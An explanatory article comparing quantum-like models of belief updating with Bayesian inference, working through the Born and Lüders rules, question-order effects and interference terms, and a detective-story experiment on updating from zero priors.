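# Quantum-like models of belief updating compared with Bayesian inference

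## Bayes's rule and probabilities computed from vectors

Quantum-like models of belief updating describe how people revise their beliefs and make judgments under uncertainty, using the probability rules of quantum theory but not its physics. Psychologists, physicists and mathematicians have built them since the 1990s as an alternative to Bayesian models, which represent a person's beliefs as ordinary probabilities and revise them by Bayes's rule. Both kinds of model assign a probability to each possible answer to a question. Bayesian models compute it from a set of possibilities, while quantum-like models compute it from a vector, an arrow with a direction and a length. As a result, evidence changes beliefs differently in the two kinds of model.

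### Bayes's rule

Classical probability begins with a set that contains every way things might be, the sample space. An event is a subset of it, and the event's probability is the total weight of the possibilities inside. Take 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a certain illness. A test comes out positive for 80 of the 100 ill people and for 180 of the 900 healthy ones. A doctor who knows only that a patient is one of the 1,000 gives illness a probability of 0.10, the prior. Then the patient tests positive. The doctor sets aside everyone who would have tested negative, which leaves 260 people, 80 of them ill, and the probability of illness rises to 80/260, or about 0.31. This is the posterior. Bayes's rule is the same calculation in symbols, with H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and P(E | H) for the probability of E given H:

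P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here that is 0.8 × 0.10 / 0.26.

Evidence can come in any order. Suppose that half of the ill people and a quarter of the healthy ones also have a fever, whatever their test result. A doctor who learns of the test first and the fever second moves from 0.10 to 0.31 and then to 0.47. Learning of the fever first takes the doctor to 0.18, and the test then brings the figure to the same 0.47. Both routes end with the same 85 people, those with a fever and a positive test, and it makes no difference which condition the doctor applied first. (A Bayesian can still react to order when the order itself is informative, for instance when a lawyer is known to save the weakest witness for last.)

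Bayes's rule can't change a prior of 0 or 1. It multiplies the prior by a factor, so a prior of 0 stays at 0, and a prior of 1 leaves every alternative at 0. Very small priors also change little in absolute terms. If the illness had a prior of one in a million, the positive test would raise it only to about four in a million. Statisticians call this property Cromwell's rule. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017) explain in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* that the name comes from Oliver Cromwell, who urged the Church of Scotland's synod "to think it possible that you may be mistaken". A reasoner who wants to stay open-minded should therefore give even far-fetched hypotheses a little probability.

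The law of total probability also holds. The share of people who test positive equals the share who are ill times their rate of positive tests, plus the share who are healthy times theirs, or 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.26. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2009) derives the law from the rule of ordinary logic that "positive" means the same as "positive and ill, or positive and healthy". The overall share is a weighted average of the two rates, so it must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. This constraint is easy to test on people.

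All of this assumes that every event, whether it concerns the illness, the fever or the test, is a subset of the same sample space, so a single joint distribution covers every combination of answers. Busemeyer and colleagues describe this assumption as hidden. It is uncontroversial for patients and tests, but the quantum-like programme starts from the suspicion that it fails for some of the questions people ask themselves.

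### The belief state and the Born rule

Quantum probability replaces the set with a space of vectors. Pothos and Busemeyer (2013), in *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, introduce it with the example of a woman considering whether she is happy. A horizontal axis represents "happy" and a vertical axis represents "unhappy". Her belief state, which is everything she currently believes on the matter, is an arrow of length one that starts where the axes cross. For example, the arrow might reach 0.8 along the happy axis and 0.6 along the unhappy one.

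The probability that she answers "happy" comes from projecting the arrow onto the happy axis. A perpendicular from the arrow's tip to that axis marks off a projection of length 0.8. The operation is called a projector, and it keeps the part of a vector that lies along one answer and removes the rest. Under the Born rule, the probability is the squared length of the projection, 0.64. The same steps give 0.36 for "unhappy". The two probabilities add up to 1 by Pythagoras's theorem, because the arrow has length one. In symbols, the probability is ‖Eψ‖², where ψ is the belief state and E is the projector.

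The mathematician Andrew Gleason proved that squaring is the only way to assign additive probabilities to the subspaces of a vector space with three or more dimensions.

A Bayesian could assign the same probabilities, 0.64 to happy and 0.36 to unhappy, without using vectors. The approaches differ when a second question is added, such as whether the woman is employed. In a quantum-like model, the answers to this question can have their own axes, rotated from the first pair within the same plane. Suppose the "employed" axis has components of 0.6 along happy and 0.8 along unhappy. The arrow's projection onto this axis has length 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and squaring that gives a probability of about 0.92 for "employed". The same arrow therefore gives probabilities for both questions without a joint distribution over their combined answers.

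If the woman becomes certain that she is happy, her belief state lies along the happy axis, and the probability of "employed" is then 0.6 squared, or 0.36. Her belief state cannot lie on a happiness axis and an employment axis at once, so she cannot be certain about both. Such questions are called incompatible. Pothos and Busemeyer suggest a psychological reading, in which thinking about being happy makes the person a little anxious about her job. A modeller may instead treat the two questions as compatible and give each of the four combinations (happy and employed, happy and unemployed, and so on) its own axis in a four-dimensional space. The probabilities then obey all the classical laws.

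In their 2009 paper, Busemeyer and colleagues represent an undecided voter's beliefs as a vector with coordinates of −0.6963, 0.6963 and 0.1741 on the Democrat, Republican and independent axes, respectively. Squaring the coordinates gives probabilities of about 0.485 each for Democrat and Republican and 0.03 for independent. The vector holds more information than these probabilities because squaring removes the minus sign. An answer can also span more than one axis. "Democrat or Republican" corresponds to the plane through those two axes, and its probability is the squared length of the vector's projection onto that plane, 0.97.

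The voter can also consider a second question, with axes for moderate, liberal and conservative. In this invented example, the moderate axis lies in the Democrat-Republican plane, halfway between the two parties. The probability of "moderate" is zero because the voter's coordinates have opposite signs and their contributions to that axis cancel. If the minus sign were a plus, every party probability would stay the same, but the probability of "moderate" would rise from 0 to 0.97. Most differences between quantum-like and classical models come from cancellations of this kind.

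### No settled answer before the question

An arrow that lies on none of the axes for a question is a superposition of the answers. Busemeyer and Bruza explain the idea with a juror in *Quantum Models of Cognition and Decision*, the field's main textbook. On the classical view, the juror leans towards either guilty or not guilty at any given moment. The prosecutor has to assign probabilities to the verdict only because the prosecutor cannot know what the juror is thinking. When the judge asks for a verdict, the juror reports a leaning that already existed. On the quantum-like view, the juror has the potential for either verdict but no existing leaning, and the judge's request brings about a definite verdict. No further information about the juror would remove the need for probabilities. If the judge asks again immediately, the juror will repeat the verdict.

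The physicist Diederik Aerts used to think about a more everyday case. A child who is asked "Are you hungry?" says no, but says yes when offered chocolate. Asked again about hunger, the child now says yes. In *From Quantum Cognition to Conceptuality Interpretation I*, Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo (2024) compare the chocolate question to a measurement in physics, which changes the state of the thing measured. This illustration proves little, since a Bayesian could object that the child learned from the offer that chocolate was available. An experiment has to rule out that kind of explanation.

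### Why psychologists looked for an alternative

Researchers who work on quantum-like models acknowledge that Bayesian models have a good record in psychology. Their case for the quantum-like approach rests on findings, many by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, that people's judgments systematically violate the rules of classical probability. People judge "A and B" more probable than B alone (the conjunction fallacy). Answers to opinion polls change when the pollster swaps two questions, and doctors reach different conclusions when they receive the same clinical information in a different order.

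An experiment with the prisoner's dilemma bears on the law of total probability. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting pays better whatever the other player does. Eldar Shafir and Tversky ran the game in 1992 under three conditions, which *Quantum Cognition* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2022) compares. When players knew that their opponent had defected, 3% cooperated. When they knew that their opponent had cooperated, 16% did. When they did not know, 37% cooperated. If not knowing were simply a mixture of the two known cases, the law of total probability would require the last figure to fall between 3% and 16%.

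Under classical probability, a person who reports an opinion is stating something already in their mind and learns nothing new, so the report should not change later judgments. But when Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon gave participants a hypothetical legal case in 1999, the participants' ratings of the arguments shifted to agree better with the verdict they had reached.

Psychologists had explanations for most of these effects before anyone applied quantum theory to them. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the conjunction fallacy to similarity, arguing that people rate a description as probable when it resembles the person described. Pothos and Busemeyer find such heuristics intuitive but vague, with little predictive power because nothing connects one heuristic to the next. Bayesian models, by contrast, derive everything from a few axioms, but the findings appear to violate some of those axioms.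 Quantum probability appealed to Pothos and Busemeyer as a middle position. Its axioms are also few, so a model that explains one effect makes predictions about others, but they are looser than the Bayesian ones.

None of this refutes classical probability as an account of the mind, and Pothos and Busemeyer do not claim it does. People may misunderstand the question or estimate probabilities from a few noisy memories, and classical models built on such ideas have become serious competitors to the quantum models.

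### Where the models came from

The idea of a link between quantum theory and thought is about as old as quantum theory. Niels Bohr, one of the theory's founders, believed that its principles might apply to human knowledge, and he may have taken his notion of complementarity, that some measurements exclude one another, from the psychologist William James. Bohr never built a model, and Aerts and a student published what is usually counted as the first in 1995. It appeared in the opening issue of *Foundations of Science*, which they chose partly in the hope that a new journal's reviewers would be more open than most. Aerts and colleagues say the field began to develop only ten years later. Andrei Khrennikov, Harald Atmanspacher and Robert Bordley were also early contributors, and Jerome Busemeyer, Peter Bruza, Emmanuel Pothos, Reinhard Blutner and Emmanuel Haven then helped to turn the idea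 into a research programme. A special issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* in 2009 introduced it to people who work with experimental data. *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme* (Huang, Epping and colleagues, 2025) covers probability judgment, causal inference, decisions, memory and perception.

Most researchers in the programme use the vector to represent a person's state of mind. The Brussels group around Aerts instead uses it to represent the state of a concept, such as "pet fish", and treats people's minds as acting on the concept like measuring devices. Aerts and colleagues concede that this choice is partly a matter of philosophy.

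Quantum-like models involve no claim that the brain runs on quantum processes. *Quantum-like modeling in biology with open quantum systems and instruments* (Basieva, Khrennikov and Ozawa, 2020) uses the term "quantum-like" because a system can process information according to quantum rules without being a quantum physical system. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff do make a physical claim, tracing consciousness to quantum computation inside neurons, but their hypothesis is hotly contested. The two kinds of theory are easily confused because Hameroff has used the phrase "quantum cognition" for his kind, while most psychologists use it for quantum-like models. Busemeyer and Bruza compare their borrowing of quantum mathematics with the use of diffusion mathematics, which physicists developed to describe particles jostling in a liquid and others now apply to finance and the spread of disease without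 assuming the same physical process.

### Two meanings of "non-Bayesian"

People's judgments can be non-Bayesian without being quantum. Basieva and colleagues cite an observation by the psychologists Lori Van Wallendael and Reid Hastie that people who receive information about one hypothesis tend to revise its probability and leave the others unchanged, so the total no longer equals one. Someone trying to follow Bayes's rule but doing it badly might well make such judgments.

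"Non-Bayesian" can also describe the updating rule, as it does when Khrennikov (2026), in *Natural Versus Artificial Intelligence in the Light of Quantum-Like Cognition*, calls quantum inference non-Bayesian. In a quantum-like model, a person updates on evidence by projecting their belief state onto the subspace for that evidence and rescaling it to length one (the Lüders rule). The new state then gives the new probabilities. A person could follow these steps without error and still disagree with Bayes's rule about incompatible questions, while agreeing with it about compatible ones. A departure from Bayes's rule in an experiment therefore doesn't show which rule, if any, the participants were following. Evidence for the quantum rule has to come from results that it predicts correctly and that a careless or noisy Bayesian would not produce.

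## How the quantum rule revises a belief

The Lüders rule takes its name from the physicist Gerhart Lüders, who published it in 1951 to describe how a measurement changes the state of a physical system. In a quantum-like model, a question that someone answers or a piece of evidence that someone accepts takes the place of the measurement. Projecting the belief state onto the subspace for the answer removes everything that conflicts with it, and rescaling the shortened arrow to length one keeps the total probability at 1. With ψ for the belief state and E for the projector, the new state is

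ψ′ = Eψ / ‖Eψ‖

### One update, step by step

The undecided voter has coordinates of −0.6963, 0.6963 and 0.1741 on the Democrat, Republican and independent axes. The voter now rules out the independent, which means accepting "Democrat or Republican". Projecting onto the plane through those two axes sets the third coordinate to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged. The projected arrow has a length of about 0.985, and dividing by that length gives coordinates of −0.707 and 0.707. Squaring these gives each party a probability of 0.5. A Bayesian who ruled out the independent would divide each party's earlier probability, 0.485, by their total, 0.97, and also get 0.5.

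The update preserves the minus sign, so the two parties' contributions to the "moderate" axis still cancel and its probability stays at 0. Under an earlier rule, which John von Neumann proposed in 1932, the probability could change, because the measuring device also selects particular axes inside the plane and the system ends up on one of them. If those were the two party axes, the voter would become either a Democrat or a Republican, and the probability of "moderate" would rise from 0 to 0.5, even though the voter had learned nothing that distinguishes the two parties.

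Lüders objected to this in a paper available in English as Kirkpatrick's *Translation of G. Lüders' Über die Zustandsänderung durch den Meßprozeß*. He argued that a measurement that reveals little should change the state little, and that one with a single possible result should not change it at all. The change should also depend only on the state and the quantity measured, not on the measuring device. According to *Whose Projection Postulate?* (2024), Paul Dirac had already stated the rule now named after Lüders.

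A perpendicular is the shortest path from the arrow's tip to the subspace, so the new state is the closest one to the old state that makes the answer certain. *Deterministic Underlying States are incompatible with a Counterfactual account of Lüders' rule* (2025) derives this property from the definition of projection. On a psychological reading, a person who accepts an answer changes their mind just enough to accommodate it.

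Modellers can use rules other than the Lüders rule, which is one special case of what Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, call an instrument. Physicists have proposed other quantum analogues of Bayes's rule. *Lüders' and quantum Jeffrey's rules as entropic projections* (2014), for example, gives a quantum version of Jeffrey's rule, which updates beliefs on uncertain evidence.

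### The rule for a density matrix

A vector describes one person in one state of mind. A researcher who studies a varied group, or who does not know which state a person is in, needs a density matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each axis. For a single vector with real coordinates, each entry is the row's coordinate times the column's coordinate. The voter's table has the party probabilities 0.485, 0.485 and 0.03 on its diagonal, and −0.485 in the two entries that pair Democrat with Republican. For a group, the table is the weighted average of the members' tables.

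With ρ for the density matrix, the Born rule gives an answer the probability Tr(Eρ), where Tr (the trace) is the sum of the diagonal entries. The Lüders rule becomes

ρ′ = EρE / Tr(EρE)

For the voter, multiplying by E on both sides sets the independent row and column to zero. The remaining diagonal entries add up to 0.97, the probability of the answer. Dividing the matrix by 0.97 gives 0.5 on the diagonal for each party and −0.5 in the two off-diagonal entries that link them, the same state that the vector rule produced.

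Brody (2023), in *Quantum formalism for the dynamics of cognitive psychology*, uses a coin toss to explain what the off-diagonal entries do. A fair coin that has landed out of sight is either heads or tails. Physicists call its state mixed, and its density matrix has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. A person still trying to guess the result has settled on neither, so their state is a superposition, with 0.5 in all four entries. The two states have the same diagonal, so an experiment that asks only about heads or tails can't distinguish them, but one that adds an incompatible second question can.

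### States first, probabilities afterwards

Bayes's rule takes probabilities in and gives probabilities out. The Lüders rule never handles a probability directly. It changes the state, and the Born rule then reads probabilities off the result. If H is the projector for a hypothesis and E the projector for the evidence, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence is

P(H after E) = ‖HEψ‖² / ‖Eψ‖²

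The prior probability of H does not appear in this formula. Basieva and colleagues regard this as the crucial feature of the scheme in their 2017 paper on Cromwell's rule. In a 2020 paper on biological systems, Basieva and colleagues add that the probabilities alone are not enough to carry out the update. For example, if the voter's minus sign were a plus, ruling out the independent would still give each party 0.5, but "moderate" would then have a probability of 1 instead of 0.

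In a quantum-like model, answering a question can change the belief state. This complicates experiments, because researchers often ask people how probable a hypothesis seems before showing them any evidence. The 2017 paper assumes that people can return to their original belief state after reporting such a judgment. It describes this assumption as natural for a mind working on a problem, though implausible for a particle, and notes that it may be very restrictive in some settings. A modeller can avoid the assumption by skipping the prior judgment and starting from the belief state.

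### When the rule gives Bayes's answer

The Lüders rule reproduces Bayes's rule exactly when hypotheses and evidence share one set of axes. The patients from the medical example fall into four groups. Of the whole 1,000, 8% are ill and test positive, 2% are ill and test negative, 18% are healthy and test positive, and 72% are healthy and test negative. Give each group its own axis, and let the doctor's belief state have the square roots of these shares as coordinates:

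- ill and positive: √0.08 = 0.283
- ill and negative: √0.02 = 0.141
- healthy and positive: √0.18 = 0.424
- healthy and negative: √0.72 = 0.849

The evidence "positive" corresponds to the plane through the first and third axes. Projecting onto this plane keeps the coordinates 0.283 and 0.424 and sets the others to 0. The squared length of the projected vector is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26, the probability of a positive test. Dividing the two remaining coordinates by 0.510, the square root of 0.26, gives 0.555 and 0.832. Their squares are 0.31 for ill and 0.69 for healthy, which matches the Bayesian posterior of 80/260 for ill.

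The same steps work for any numbers. The projection leaves the coordinate √P(H and E) unchanged, and rescaling turns it into √(P(H and E) / P(E)). Its square is P(H and E) / P(E), which is Bayes's rule. Minus signs would make no difference here, because every answer is a set of axes and its probability is the sum of the squared coordinates on those axes. Brody uses one set of axes for the alternatives and another for the noise to show that, with noisy information too, the updated coordinates are the square roots of the Bayesian posterior.

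The order of the evidence also makes no difference. If the doctor also learns about the fever, the space needs eight axes, one for each combination of illness, test and fever. The projectors for "positive" and "fever" each keep four axes. Applying both, in either order, leaves the two axes they share, on which the patient has a fever and a positive test. Projectors that give the same result in either order are said to commute. As *Vistas of Algebraic Probability* (2026) sets out, any collection of commuting projectors forms an ordinary probability space, in which the product of two projectors means "and".

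The link to Bayes's rule extends beyond this special case. *Conditioning Accept-Desirability models in the context of AGM-like belief change* (2025) gives one abstract rule for conditioning that becomes Bayes's rule for classical events and the Lüders rule for subspaces. According to a theorem in *Derivation of the Born Rule and Operational Quantum Formalism* (2026), only the Lüders state meets two conditions. The new state must make the evidence certain, and any narrower answer lying inside the evidence, as "Democrat" lies inside "Democrat or Republican", must have its old probability divided by the probability of the evidence, as Bayes's rule requires. Someone who represents beliefs as vectors and accepts Bayesian conditioning for these narrower answers must therefore use the Lüders rule, which also determines the probabilities for every other question, including the incompatible ones.

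### Two incompatible questions

The differences appear when the axes for one question are rotated against the axes for another. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, illustrate this with two questions from an American opinion poll and invented numbers. Question B is whether Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy, and question A is the same about Al Gore. Write By and Bn for the axes of "yes" and "no" to B, and Ay and An for those of A. The respondent's belief state is

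ψ = 0.8367 By + 0.5477 Bn

If B comes first, the probability of "yes" is 0.8367², or 0.70, and the probability of "no" is 0.30. The axes for A sit at 45 degrees to those for B:

Ay = (By + Bn) / √2

An = (By − Bn) / √2

The projection of ψ onto Ay has length (0.8367 + 0.5477) / √2 = 0.979, so if A comes first, the probability of "yes" is 0.958 and that of "no" is 0.042.

Now ask both questions, starting with A. A respondent who says yes moves to the state Ay, which has a coordinate of 1/√2 on each B axis, so "no" to B now has a probability of 0.5. The probability of "A yes, then B no" is 0.958 × 0.5, or 0.48. In the opposite order, the respondent says no to B with a probability of 0.30 and moves to the state Bn, from which "yes" to A has a probability of 0.5. "B no, then A yes" comes to 0.15. The full set of results is:

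| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| A yes, B no | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| A no, B yes | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| A no, B no | 0.02 | 0.15 |

A single joint distribution would make the two columns identical. In general, the probability of one answer followed by another is the squared length of the state vector ψ after both projections. If A and B are the projectors for the two answers, this is ‖BAψ‖² when A is applied first and ‖ABψ‖² when B is applied first. If the projectors commute, BA equals AB and the order cannot matter, so an order effect requires incompatible questions.

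The same example shows how far the rule can depart from Bayes's. Whichever way respondents answer A, they say yes to B half the time afterwards. A Bayesian who takes these figures as likelihoods would learn nothing about A from the answer to B, and would keep a prior of 0.958 for "A yes" unchanged. The Lüders rule moves it to 0.5. The Lüders rule can also raise a probability from zero, which Bayes's rule cannot do. A respondent who has just said no to B gives "B yes" a probability of 0, but this rises to 0.5 if the respondent then says yes to A.

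### The interference term

Respondents who hear question A first say yes to it with probability 0.958. According to the table, those who answer B first say yes to A with probability 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. The law of total probability requires the two probabilities to be equal, but they differ by 0.458.

The gap comes from adding before squaring. The length of the projection onto Ay has two parts, one for each answer to B. The part through By is 0.8367 × 0.7071 = 0.592, and the part through Bn is 0.5477 × 0.7071 = 0.387. A respondent who never considers B has settled on neither answer, so the two parts add up to 0.979 and the Born rule squares the total. When a respondent answers B first, they have settled on one answer, so the model squares each part separately, giving 0.35 and 0.15, and then adds the squares.

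School algebra supplies the difference, since (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy. Here x² is P(By) × P(Ay | By), and y² is P(Bn) × P(Ay | Bn), where the bar means "after". Substituting them gives

P(Ay) = P(By)P(Ay | By) + P(Bn)P(Ay | Bn) + 2√[P(By)P(Ay | By) × P(Bn)P(Ay | Bn)]

The first two terms are the law of total probability. The last is the interference term, which in the example equals 2√(0.35 × 0.15) = 0.458 and raises the probability of "A yes" from 0.50 to 0.958. For "A no" the two parts have opposite signs, so the term is −0.458 and reduces 0.50 to 0.042. The density matrix contains the same information. For this respondent it has 0.70 and 0.30 on the diagonal and 0.458 in the other two entries. Setting those two entries to 0 turns the superposition into a mixed state, in which "A yes" has a probability of 0.50.

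In larger spaces the parts are vectors instead of numbers. The projection Aψ splits into ABψ, which runs through "yes" to B, and AB′ψ, which runs through "no", where B′ is the projector for "no". The interference term is twice the inner product of these two vectors (its real part, if the coordinates are complex). If A and B commute, the vectors are perpendicular and the term vanishes. Conversely, Lüders proved in his 1951 paper that if asking one question first leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged in every possible state, the projectors must commute. The condition has to cover every state because two incompatible questions can produce no interference for a particular person's belief state.

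Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?*, interpret the idea psychologically. A judge may decide in favour of punishment while still undecided about guilt. If the judge must decide on guilt first, the indecision ends and the probability of punishment may change.

### The phase angle

In the full theory, coordinates can be complex numbers, which have a direction as well as a size. The two parts of the projection can then meet at any angle θ, the phase. The interference term becomes

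2 cos θ √[P(By)P(Ay | By) × P(Bn)P(Ay | Bn)]

The worked example has θ = 0, so the cosine is 1 and the parts reinforce each other fully. The probability of "A yes" would be 0.73 at 60 degrees, 0.50 at 90 degrees (in agreement with the law of total probability), and 0.042 at 180 degrees. Changing θ would not change the answers of respondents who answer B first.

The phase θ is therefore a free parameter, because measuring how people answer B, and how they answer A afterwards, does not determine it. If 73% say yes when A comes first, a modeller can match that figure exactly by setting θ to 60 degrees. The match does not support the model, because some value of θ would fit any figure from 4% to 96%. The formula becomes testable only when something else fixes θ, for example when the same value has to account for several conditions. Real vectors in three or more dimensions allow the same freedom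 as complex ones, since they can also meet at any angle. Brody works with real vectors throughout and knows of no psychological finding that requires complex ones.

The Lüders rule alone can't reproduce one of the best-known results, the cooperation rates in Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemma. There, 37% of uninformed players cooperated, against 3% after a known defection and 16% after known cooperation. Suppose that learning the opponent's move changes a player's state by the Lüders rule, and let p be the probability that an uninformed player gives to defection. With the most favourable phase, the probability of cooperating is (√(0.03p) + √(0.16(1 − p)))², which is at most 0.03 + 0.16, or 19%, for any p. Larger subspaces don't raise this limit, because the length of the sum of two vectors can't exceed the sum of their lengths. Averaging over players who differ from one another doesn't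 raise it either. A quantum-like model that reaches 37% must let something besides the players' knowledge differ between the conditions.

### Symmetric conditional probabilities

When each answer corresponds to a single axis, the quantum rule makes another unusual prediction. A respondent who says yes to B moves to the state By, whatever their state was before. The probability of "yes" to A is then the squared length of By's projection onto Ay, which depends only on the angle between the two axes. That angle is the same measured from either side, so

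P(Ay | By) = P(By | Ay)

In the worked example, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence and the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis are both 0.5. Wang and Busemeyer call this equality the law of reciprocity and regard it as a challenging prediction for the social sciences, because conditional probabilities are rarely symmetric. In the medical example, an ill person tests positive with a probability of 0.8, but a person who tests positive is ill with a probability of only 0.31. Under Bayes's rule, the two probabilities can be equal only if the hypothesis and the evidence are equally probable to begin with, or if they never occur together.

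One-dimensional answers impose two further restrictions. Everyone who says yes to B ends up in the same state, so people who were almost certain of "yes" to A and people who were almost certain of "no" then hold identical views on A. And if the whole space has only two dimensions, P(Ay | By) and P(Ay | Bn) must add up to 1, because they are the squared coordinates of Ay on the B axes. The fever in the medical example would break this rule, since it affects half of the ill people and a quarter of the healthy ones, which adds up to only 3/4.

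Real respondents also break the symmetry. In the Gallup poll behind Wang and Busemeyer's example, about 92% of those who first called Clinton honest then said the same of Gore, while about 74% of those who first called Gore honest then said the same of Clinton. A model with one axis per answer cannot produce both figures.

Larger subspaces remove the restriction. In Wang and Busemeyer's general model, each axis stands for a pattern of features that a person may attribute to a politician, and "yes" covers every pattern that counts as honest, so two people can both say yes and still hold different beliefs. Suppose a voter is equally drawn to Democrat, Republican and independent, with a coordinate of 0.577 on each axis. If the voter accepts "Democrat or independent", which is a plane, the probability of "moderate" becomes 0.25. If the voter accepts "moderate" first, the probability of "Democrat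 or independent" is 0.5. The prior state also matters again. A voter undecided between only Democrat and Republican, with equal positive coordinates on those two axes, would have reached 0.5 for "moderate" after accepting the same plane.

The drawback of adding dimensions is flexibility. Each one brings more coordinates for the belief state and more angles between the questions, and a model with enough of them can match many patterns of answers after the fact. Some symmetry remains in any number of dimensions, however. A person who says yes to A first reaches one state, and the same person would reach another by saying yes to B first. Each state is a single arrow, even when the answers are large subspaces, so their inner product is the same in either direction. Wang and Busemeyer use this symmetry to derive a prediction about question order that has no free parameters.

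## Experiment: a theft with a suspect nobody suspected

Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability of zero, but the Lüders rule can. According to *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (2008), the statistician Dennis Lindley named the Bayesian restriction "Cromwell's rule". Basieva and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's judgments obey it. They used a detective story because the culprit in such stories is often someone the reader had dismissed.

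### The story and the two groups

In the first experiment, 57 students at the University of California, Irvine, read a story online about a wealthy couple, John and Jane. Jane keeps her jewellery in a box and often leaves the key in the lock. The other characters are the couple's children, Chad (aged 11) and Cheryl (9), their neighbours Matt and Mary, a cleaner, a gardener and a professional burglar. Some of them need money, including the cleaner, who can't afford hospital care for her sick child. One Sunday evening Jane finds the box empty. The students rated the probability that each of the nine characters, or somebody else, was the thief, and the software made them adjust the ratings until they added up to 100. Chad's average rating was 1.5%, and 76% of the students gave him exactly 0.

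The students then continued in two groups. The 31 students in the motive group learned that Chad and a friend had crashed the friend's father's car, and that a mechanic was threatening to go to Chad's family or the police unless Chad paid for the repairs. They also read that Jane's jewellery would cover the cost. When these students rated the suspects again, Chad's average rating was 34%.

The 26 students in the claim group read almost the same text, but presented as a "claim about Chad" that might or might not be true. On average, they gave the claim a probability of 40%, then raised it to 79% after learning that Chad had certainly stolen the jewellery and admitted it.

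A second experiment, with 58 students, repeated the procedure with John as the unlikely thief and secret gambling debts as his motive. The averages were very similar:

| Average rating | Chad | John |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt, before the motive | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Guilt, after the motive | 34% | 39% |
| Claim, before the confession | 40% | 41% |
| Claim, after the confession | 79% | 83% |

The researchers needed the claim group because no rating scale can tell a prior of exactly zero from a very small one. They therefore tested a consequence of Bayes's rule that holds for priors of any size. With G for guilt and M for the motive,

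P(G | M) / P(G) = P(M | G) / P(M)

By Bayes' rule, learning of the motive must multiply the probability of guilt by the same factor as learning of the guilt multiplies the probability of the motive. The motive group's judgments give the first factor, and the claim group's give the second. The researchers used separate groups because they expected students to find judging both confusing. On average, the first factor was about 23 for Chad and 24 for John, while the second was about 2 for each.

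### How far Bayes's rule lets suspicion rise

Of 1,000 equally probable versions of the story, Chad is the thief in 15, and the claim about the car is true in 400. A reader who learns that the claim is true can rule out the other 600. Chad is then guilty in at most 15 of the remaining 400, or 3.75%, which would require the claim to be true in every version in which he is the thief. Students put the probability of the claim at 79% after the confession, which lowers the figure to about 3%. The maximum for John is 3.9%.

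This ceiling applies to one person, but the ratings are averages over different people. The average of a varied group can exceed the ceiling, because a student who gave Chad 10%, and who would also have given the claim 10%, could have become certain of his guilt without breaking Bayes's rule. But students who began at exactly zero should not have moved, and only one of the 31 students in the motive group left Chad at zero. If the 24% who began above zero had all become certain of Chad's guilt, the average would have reached only 24%, short of 34%.

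For the statistical test, the researchers divided each student's earlier rating by the later one, a ratio that is defined even when the earlier rating is zero. They left out the few students whose later rating was zero. The ratios differed clearly between the two groups on a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the ratios and checks whether one group's tend to be lower (p = 0.000005 for Chad and 0.000002 for John). Because the test uses only the ranking, the result would hardly change if the zeros were really very small numbers.

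The quality of the answers is a concern. Before the story reached the theft, the students answered four very easy questions, such as how probable it is that Jane, whose daughter appears in the story, has a daughter. In each experiment, 23 of the 55 students in the analysis got at least two of the four wrong. The difference between the groups remained significant without them (p = 0.006 and 0.004), but that left only 32 students per experiment.

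### The quantum-like explanation

To show how someone with zero probability of guilt can become a suspect, Basieva and colleagues describe a detective who divides all suspicion between two people. If the detective suspects both equally, the belief state has coordinates of 0.707, 0.707 and 0 on the axes e1, e2 and e3, so the third person has a probability of zero. The detective then accepts evidence represented by the direction (e2 + e3)/√2, halfway between the second and third axes.

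The belief state's projection onto this direction has length 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5, so the evidence had a probability of 0.25. The rescaled belief state lies along the evidence direction, with coordinates 0, 0.707 and 0.707. The second and third suspects now each have a probability of one half, and the first has dropped to zero.

The rise is possible because the evidence is incompatible with the question of who did it. The old belief state overlaps with the evidence direction through the second suspect, and that direction also has a component on the third. Basieva and colleagues interpret this psychologically as a shift between perspectives. From the first, John is a respectable doctor and an absurd suspect. News of his gambling brings a second perspective, in which his weakness endangers his marriage and his guilt is easy to imagine.

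To model the experimental data, the researchers gave one axis to each of the nine characters and one to "others." The coordinates of the belief state are the square roots of the average first ratings. A single vector, f, represents the news of the motive, and projecting the belief state onto f yields the average second ratings, including Chad's 34%.

### Testing the explanation on the claim ratings

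The paper fits this model only to the ratings of the suspects. The ratings of the claim can also be used to test the model. The calculations below are not from the paper.

The model represents the evidence as a single direction, so students who first rated Chad at 0%, rated him at 10% or were sure the burglar did it would all end up rating him at 34%. In the experiment, the second ratings of Chad ranged from below 10% to above 90%.

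A projector onto f also requires f to have length one, but the squared coordinates of the printed vector add up to about 1.14. The printed f is the final belief state stretched by about 7%, so that the projection lands on the observed ratings without the rescaling step. Shrinking it back to length one restores the 34%, because its squared coordinates are then the average second ratings. The model reproduces Chad's jump because f was built from those ratings, which already include the jump.

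Once f is fixed, the Born rule determines how probable the claim should have seemed. The first belief state gives it a probability of about 77%, but the students gave it 40%. A student certain of Chad's guilt should give it 34%, because conditional probabilities between single directions are symmetric, but the students gave it 79%. The confession therefore makes the claim much less probable in the model, whereas it nearly doubled the claim's probability in the experiment. The model for John fails in the same way, with a fall from 72% to 39% where the students' probability rose from 41% to 83%.

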